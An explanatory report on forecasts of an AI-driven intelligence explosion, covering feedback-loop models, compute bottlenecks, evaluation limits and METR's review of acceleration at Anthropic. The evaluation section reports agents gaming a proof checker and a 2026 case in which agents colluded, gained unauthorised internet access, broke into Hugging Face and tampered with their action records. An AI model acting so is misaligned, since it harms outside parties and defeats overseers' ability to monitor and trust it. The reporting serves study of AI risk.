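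With every input at its median, the model's speed-up comes almost entirely from the sudden addition of labour at the start, rather than from the feedback that follows. Software had been doubling every three months, and the initial eightfold speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. The doubling time then falls slowly to just under ten days. After eight doublings, r has dropped below 1 and progress begins to slow. The first year contains about 26 doublings, compared with four at the recent pace, which amounts to six and a half years of software progress. That is equivalent to a little over three years of overall AI progress, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute. The more dramatic results need a higher r, a more distant ceiling or a larger initial boost.

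This makes the forecast depend less on whether r is slightly above or below 1 and more on the initial eightfold boost. The evidence for that boost is a handful of interviews and simple calculations. The boost would also arrive gradually if AI took over research one task at a time. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which the boost builds up over five years, and still thought three years of progress would probably fit into one.

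### Why the time per generation matters

These formulas treat improvement as continuous, although a better research agent can't do any research until somebody has built it. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If A_n is the system's ability after n trips and f(A_n) is the gain from the next one, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If each trip takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however quickly the gains grow. The curve can become vertical, as it does in the simple formula when r is above 1, only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.

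In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. This happens only if the doubling times shrink quickly enough. If they are one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total grows without limit, and speed keeps increasing but never becomes infinite.

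| Generation time | Gain in each generation | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same amount | Steady, in a straight line |
| Fixed | The same percentage | Exponential |
| Fixed | A rising percentage, without limit | Faster than exponential, but never vertical |
| Halves each time | The same amount | Vertical within a finite time |

Surprisingly, the curve in the last row becomes vertical even though the gains don't grow, because they arrive closer and closer together.

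Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum, since training a model or running an experiment always takes some time. In that case, progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain and accelerate as agents took over and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress could settle into a much faster exponential rate and finally level off near some limit.

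Davidson and Houlden had considered a milder form of this problem, in which developers could use part of each software improvement to shorten training instead of making the model better. In one version of their model, training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and this requirement hardly changes the chance of fitting three years of progress into one. The two papers are compatible, because Davidson and Houlden forecast a limited burst and Ord's theorem is about growth without limit. But their version with shrinking training times assumes that training can become as short as necessary, which Ord doubts.

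A minimum generation time doesn't make the process safe. Ord points out that research running at a constant ten times its human speed would produce a decade of progress every year, even without accelerating. Long generations could also make progress more abrupt. If researchers found enough improvements to double efficiency every 11 days but released a new model only every three months, each model could contain about eight doublings, a 256-fold efficiency gain over the last. Developers can make these steps smaller by adding some improvements to existing models, but people would still have fewer intermediate systems to test.

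A runaway would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could come from a process approaching a vertical curve, or from one that keeps adding ten points a month and never becomes vertical. The outcome depends on the loop's whole future path, which a few months of data can't determine. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which are easier to observe than r.

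### Adding several loops together

A software loop too weak to sustain itself could still contribute to an acceleration if other loops helped. Cunningham and colleagues give a way to add up the loops using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%, and a loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.4%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

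Existing discoveries also affect new ones directly, by providing tools or by using up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates if this direct effect and the loop through AI capability add up to more than 1, which is equivalent to r > 1. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions correspond to a direct effect of 0.75 and a loop of 0.3, for a total of 1.05, only slightly above the threshold.

Other feedback loops are economic. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition to show that progress accelerates when the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. When research is fully automated, the software loop contributes r to this sum, so an r of 0.7 would be enough if the economic loops contributed more than 0.3.

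But this condition doesn't determine how long the acceleration takes. The world's supply of chips can't grow quickly, so acceleration driven only by the economic loops would probably take years. For a takeoff within months, the software loop has to be strong enough almost by itself, or the initial boost has to be very large.

People still do much of the research, so the loop is weaker than it would be if fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point recently raised it by roughly 9%, based on a survey of engineers that probably overstates the benefit. They expect this figure to rise as models improve.

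Progress might also speed up only in work that is easy to check. Agents could get much better at optimising software while improving slowly at most other work.

Even within software, an acceleration can stall. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the compute, and agents know how to improve only one of them. If they cut the compute that part needs almost to zero, the whole process becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on that part achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends when the other part uses most of the compute, and progress picks up again only if agents learn to improve that part too.

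## What could hold the acceleration back?

Automated research could run short of compute for experiments, reliable ways to score results, or time. For a takeoff within months, compute for experiments matters most. The only direct attempt to measure its importance produced opposite results depending on how one counts experiments. Most other obstacles would slow a takeoff or confine it to certain kinds of work.

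*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would happen without any of these obstacles. The average of estimates from three fields of AI research implies that after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper is not fully independent of Forethought's forecasts.

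### Experiments need compute

An idea for training a better model is of little use until it has been tested, and testing requires chips. If a million agents share a fixed number of chips, most of their ideas may have to wait to be tested. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, the agents' work) can replace another (chips).

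Let L be research labour, K the compute available for experiments and F the resulting research output. Economists often use the formula

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity is σ, and the two halves give labour and compute equal weight. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1, and then only labour grows. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 1 / (½ + 1/(2L))

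Ten times the labour raises output to about 1.8. As L grows further, the last term shrinks towards zero, so output can never exceed 2. For any elasticity below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

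The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4.

Progress could still speed up a lot before reaching a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.8, and ignoring duplicated work, 900 times the labour raises output about eightfold. That eightfold increase matches Davidson and Houlden's median guess for a newly automated company. The full initial boost could therefore happen, but adding more labour after that could at most double the speed again.

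### Two ways to count experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should have responded by using far more compute per employee. In symbols,

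ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 0.5 means that compute per employee rises by about 40%. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which means that it rises sixfold. On this measure, labour and compute replace each other easily, so a fixed supply of chips need not stop a runaway.

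Their other method counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, by dividing research compute by training compute. As models grow, the same research compute allows fewer of these experiments. Training compute grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. This method gave an elasticity of −0.10. A value below zero is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

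Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, and the two methods give different results because they rely on different interpretations of this shift. If compute was getting cheaper, the shift suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute, whereas if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

The data aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs,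 which suggests that research used more compute than training.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the method used, falling to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. That is below the threshold of 1, but the ceiling at that value is nearly 300-fold, too high to matter much in practice.

The dispute is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full size, but they already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models. If a test a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether progress can keep accelerating. To escape the compute bottleneck, agents would have to keep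 finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests.

More efficient software may not solve the problem either. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but if the developer also uses it to train better models, full-size experiments become more demanding at the same rate.

Companies could produce much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

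### Advances that pay off only at scale

Some good ideas look useless in small tests. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, dates from 2019. Developers first tested it mainly on models so small that memory hardly mattered, but it later became an important part of several large models.

Some algorithmic advances help mainly in large models, while others help at any size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the first kind compute-dependent. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any size together reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 3.5. Compute-dependent advances can reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more in large models, and Josephson credits them with perhaps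 99% of all the savings so far. If that pattern continues, agents limited to small experiments would miss the most valuable ideas.

The 99% figure depends almost entirely on one invention, the transformer, and designs derived from it. One example is weak evidence about where the next large gain will come from. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that added up. Josephson's team also tested only one small model, and left out reinforcement learning and thinking time, which have driven much of the recent progress.

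Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips. An experiment of that size may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent advance without a full training run. The reply also weakens the case for a bottleneck, because a laboratory with a million chips could run thousands of such experiments at once.

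Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of the study, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train small models by a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with 2.5 for the largest models. Over five years, that is a reduction of about eightfold for small models and nearly a hundredfold for large ones. Chan and colleagues warn that if gains from better algorithms depend on growing compute in this way, estimates of r, the returns to research, would be too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

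Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the capability that results. Forecasters usually assume that C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Agents could then improve the algorithms a thousandfold without raising capability, because compute is the limit. But if the developer later increased compute tenfold, capability would rise a hundredfold, to a million. Without the better algorithms, it would have risen only tenfold. In this model, the bottleneck stalls capability for a while and then makes its rise more abrupt, because the improved algorithms are already available when compute increases.

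Another possible explanation for Gundlach's result leaves more room for fast progress. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think agents with fixed compute might also look for such algorithms, but nobody knows how many exist.

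### The evaluation problem

Automated research keeps the changes that raise a score, so it depends on the score being right. Agents improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check their answers, such as proofs and many programming tasks, but nobody has a comparable check for general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and warn that self-improvement could stall without better tests.

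Agents become harder to evaluate as they improve. They master existing tests faster than people can write new ones. Once they exceed human ability, there are no human answers to compare theirs with, and people can't judge enough of their work by hand. Designers build automatic tests to detect the behaviour they expect, so these tests can easily miss a trick that nobody anticipated.

Even proof checkers can have faults that agents can exploit. In the case study by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One discovered that a bug in the checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats or get the experimenters to intervene.

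Chan and colleagues describe a more serious case at OpenAI in 2026, involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. The agents set up a shared message board and gained internet access without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

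Genewein and colleagues discuss two kinds of remedy. Developers could automate test writing, for example by having some agents set problems for others or by making agents compete. The difficulty would then rise with the agents' skill, as in self-play. But doing well in a contest only shows skill at that contest, and it is hard to assemble a set that covers general intelligence. Developers could instead judge agents by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such progress is harder to fake, but results are rare and noisy, so each round of improvement takes longer.

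AI research is easier to check than most work, because agents can change a training method and measure whether the model learns faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking costs little, such as making models more efficient to run, and less with new model designs, which need expensive trials. The difficulty of evaluation may therefore leave AI able to do much of the work of improving its own software, while making the resulting systems less useful in other fields. It also makes a takeoff harder to monitor, because a developer could miss a dangerous ability that no test covers.

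### Steps that take a fixed time

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation that assumes no obstacles, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. Developers couldn't sustain that pace if they trained every new model from scratch. They might keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to shorten each run. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far either approach could go. If the time per generation has a minimum, progress can still be very fast, but as Ord showed, it can't become infinite in a finite time.

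Physical experiments take time that software can't remove. An agent might propose a new material in seconds, but somebody still has to make it and test it. Genewein and colleagues call this the Embodied Bottleneck, and expect it to slow hardware improvements in particular. Biology has the same problem, because researchers have to wait for cells and patients to respond.

The need for physical experiments might also limit software research if AI systems can't form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that models trained on human writing may only recombine ideas that people have already had. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science known before Newton, could work out general relativity. If better AI needs ideas as new as that, agents may have to get them from observing the world,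 at the pace of ordinary science. But the Newton example is a thought experiment, and AI research could make a lot of progress by combining existing ideas.

Companies, hospitals and governments also take time to adopt new technology. This delay does little to slow automated research, because a developer can use its own agents as soon as they work. Slow adoption can even increase the danger. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

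Governments could also slow AI development on purpose, perhaps after a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausible, but expect competition between companies and between countries to work against it. Public opposition already has some effect. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

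### Is the loop far too weak?

Ramez Naam, who also doubts that large agent teams can solve much harder problems, argues more broadly against runaway acceleration in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

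In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's argument that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also sees no sign that progress has accelerated.

Naam draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold. They put the gain in research productivity at 9% per point of capability, and the threshold at 15%. The 9% is based on reports from engineers at Anthropic that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which models gained 16 points. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, each point would add only 1.5% to 3%, and the same 16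 points would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from how much one trusts engineers' reports about their own work.

The best answer to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so measuring the loop today can't rule out a runaway in two years. Smith also cites a November 2026 assessment that contradicts Naam's last point. In it, METR found faster progress at Anthropic and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

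The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research resembles mathematics because agents can check their results and practise thousands of times. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2026 they had solved a famous problem about fluid flow. Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

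The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, because a computer can check a written proof with little compute, while testing an idea for a large model may take a large training run. If experiments are the bottleneck, a shortage of chips could slow progress even if agents became excellent AI researchers.

Forecasters who disagree about these constraints may still take a fast takeoff seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

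### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may be a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, AI's effects could be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and could arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

In September 2026, Narayanan applied this view to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing. He argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process need not speed up progress. His main example is programming. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

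Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern. People can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. They would be left with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. If people have to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, the whole process can't become more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

He also warns that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and so pursues similar ideas. People can easily count papers or lines of code, but often recognise real progress only years later.

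The main weakness in this argument is that the human share of the work may keep shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the limit on the speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite economic modelling in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces explosive growth, even though some tasks are hard to automate. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard. Some still are. For example, GPT-6 fails debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

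An AI company can use a faster training method the same week it develops one, whereas ordinary software has no effect until customers find it useful. The company also knows its own work well and has a strong commercial reason to automate the remaining human tasks.

Narayanan values the human bottleneck because it gives people regular opportunities to oversee the work, but he doesn't claim it is permanent. He thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement could destroy those opportunities, and he would rather see governments regulate it than limit compute. Human involvement may therefore slow a takeoff only for as long as companies choose to keep people in the process or governments require them to.

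### Ceilings and delays

An obstacle caps the speed of progress if adding more or better agents eventually stops increasing that speed. The obstacle only delays progress if acceleration can resume once something else, such as more chips, arrives.

| Obstacle | Effect on the speed of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | A cap if the elasticity is below 1, though more chips raise it |
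| Algorithms that need large models | A delay until compute grows, possibly followed by a jump |
| Unreliable scores | A cap on work that is hard to check, with much less effect on the rest |
| Tasks that only people can do | A cap that rises as AI takes over more of them |
| Minimum length of a training run | A cap on how often new generations can appear, but not on how much each improves |
| Physical trials | A cap on hardware and medicine, with less effect on software |
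| Slow adoption | A delay to the benefits and defences, with little effect on research |
| Regulation | Either, depending on whether a rule limits the pace or requires a pause |

Once agents are plentiful, the ceiling on research speed is proportional to experimental compute, because doubling both labour and compute in the formula for research output doubles the result. At an elasticity of 0.8, ten times as much compute would raise the ceiling from 16 times the original speed to 160. A company could get part of that increase within days by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments. But if only full-size experiments are useful, enlarging its training runs by the same factor would cancel the benefit.

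## Is AI progress already speeding up, and is compute the cause?

AI has very probably improved faster since 2024 than before, at least on tasks a computer can check. Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace since October 2025, and help from AI may be the main reason. Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain that change. But the figures depend heavily on how researchers measure ability. Google DeepMind also still reported no significant speed-up in its work in October 2026.

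### Putting many tests on one scale

Because models soon master any single test, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it relies on item response theory, which places models and tests on the same scale. In a common version of the method, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

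The number a sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is two units higher succeeds 88% of the time. Old and new tests can share a scale as long as enough models have taken both.

The units of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a rise from 130 to 140 may not take the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160. A change in slope might therefore come from the scale. The forum user dprkay (2026) also suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that scores might tend to form straight lines even if ability doesn't grow that way, because people write new tests in response to the latest models and developers train models with the tests in mind.

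### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model itself may need much more or less time.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The later growth is 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

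Recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon might have barely changed or grown 13-fold. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have only a guess at how long a human would take. The best models could also do nearly all the tasks in the set, which makes the models hard to compare.

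The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be easier at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would have looked unusually fast while the best models' horizons were rising from about two to 30 minutes.

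METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities have also become harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

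These weaknesses matter for automated research, because choosing a research direction takes judgement and the choice may not produce results for months. A model's time horizon on programming tasks could keep doubling while people still make most of the important choices.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

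Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, described the trend best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had moved to a new constant rate or would keep speeding up.

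WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those in which developers have recently trained them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

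Newer data suggest that progress has moved to a faster but constant rate, at least for public models. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models lie close to a straight line. Claude Fable 5 set the last of these records in June 2026, and no public model had beaten it by 1 September.

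Compute contributed to the change in 2024, mainly through new uses. Around the same time, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these two developments. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The index had shown no clear slowdown by June 2026.

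### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores can't show what developers have achieved but not released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI in research. METR's team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people, also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided free tokens for the work.

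METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
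| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic makes almost two years of earlier progress in one year. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic had improved relatively slowly before, which makes any later gain look larger.

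METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace from rising further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). However, AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR had access to records and staff, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

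Anthropic also had money at stake because it was preparing to go public. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A rapid pace could attract both investors and regulators, so it's hard to say which result would have suited the company better.

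The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twofold. A developer crosses it when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't reliably show whether a company is above or below twofold.

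### Was the cause AI, compute or something else?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

In informal polls, some employees estimated that AI had made their work up to 12 times faster. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no.

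The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. OpenAI's models had the best score in the industry at first and Anthropic's had it later, so one speedup at each company can look like two speedups of the whole field. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

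Combining the revenue of different AI companies can give a misleading impression of acceleration. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the total revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose.

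If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should now follow a steeper but straight line, as OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper, and so should the lines of other developers that use AI heavily. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, although METR's undisclosed evidence may favour one of them.

Compute could also have caused a single jump. dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep as before. METR's statement about compute may mean only that compute did not grow faster than usual, in which case an especially large training run could explain the jump but not the steeper slope.

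More compute can speed up research without larger training runs, because developers also use it to run research agents. Citing an OpenAI chart, dprkay notes that an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of token use doubled their use between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. At that rate, 250 working days would come to nearly $2 million, though OpenAI's real cost may be a tenth of that. If AI assistance is the main cause of faster progress, the compute used to run it is also a cause. Four more doublings would bring token use to $120,000 a day, so this growth can't continue for long without much cheaper tokens.

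### How much must AI help for progress to double?

Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress, because progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If each contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

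Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research speed grows as the square root of labour. If AI makes labour L times as productive, overall progress becomes

½ + ½√L

times as fast.

| Labour productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
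| 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that the speed-up would have required a four- to ninefold gain in labour when it began, a range that allows for uncertainty about its size and cause. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates a gain of about tenfold for late 2026, as if each researcher had ten days for every one that passed outside the company.

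The estimate is close to the highest answers in Anthropic's staff polls, but those polls are weak evidence. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times. Either AI's help grew enormously within months, or much of Anthropic's acceleration had another cause. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 requires labour to be only about three times as productive, which is more plausible.

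The result also matters to the dispute over how much compute for experiments limits research. In the simple formula with equal weights for labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 means extra labour can never more than double the speed of research. If AI labour has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute bottleneck must be weaker than this elasticity implies. If most of the acceleration had other causes, the bottleneck could still be severe.

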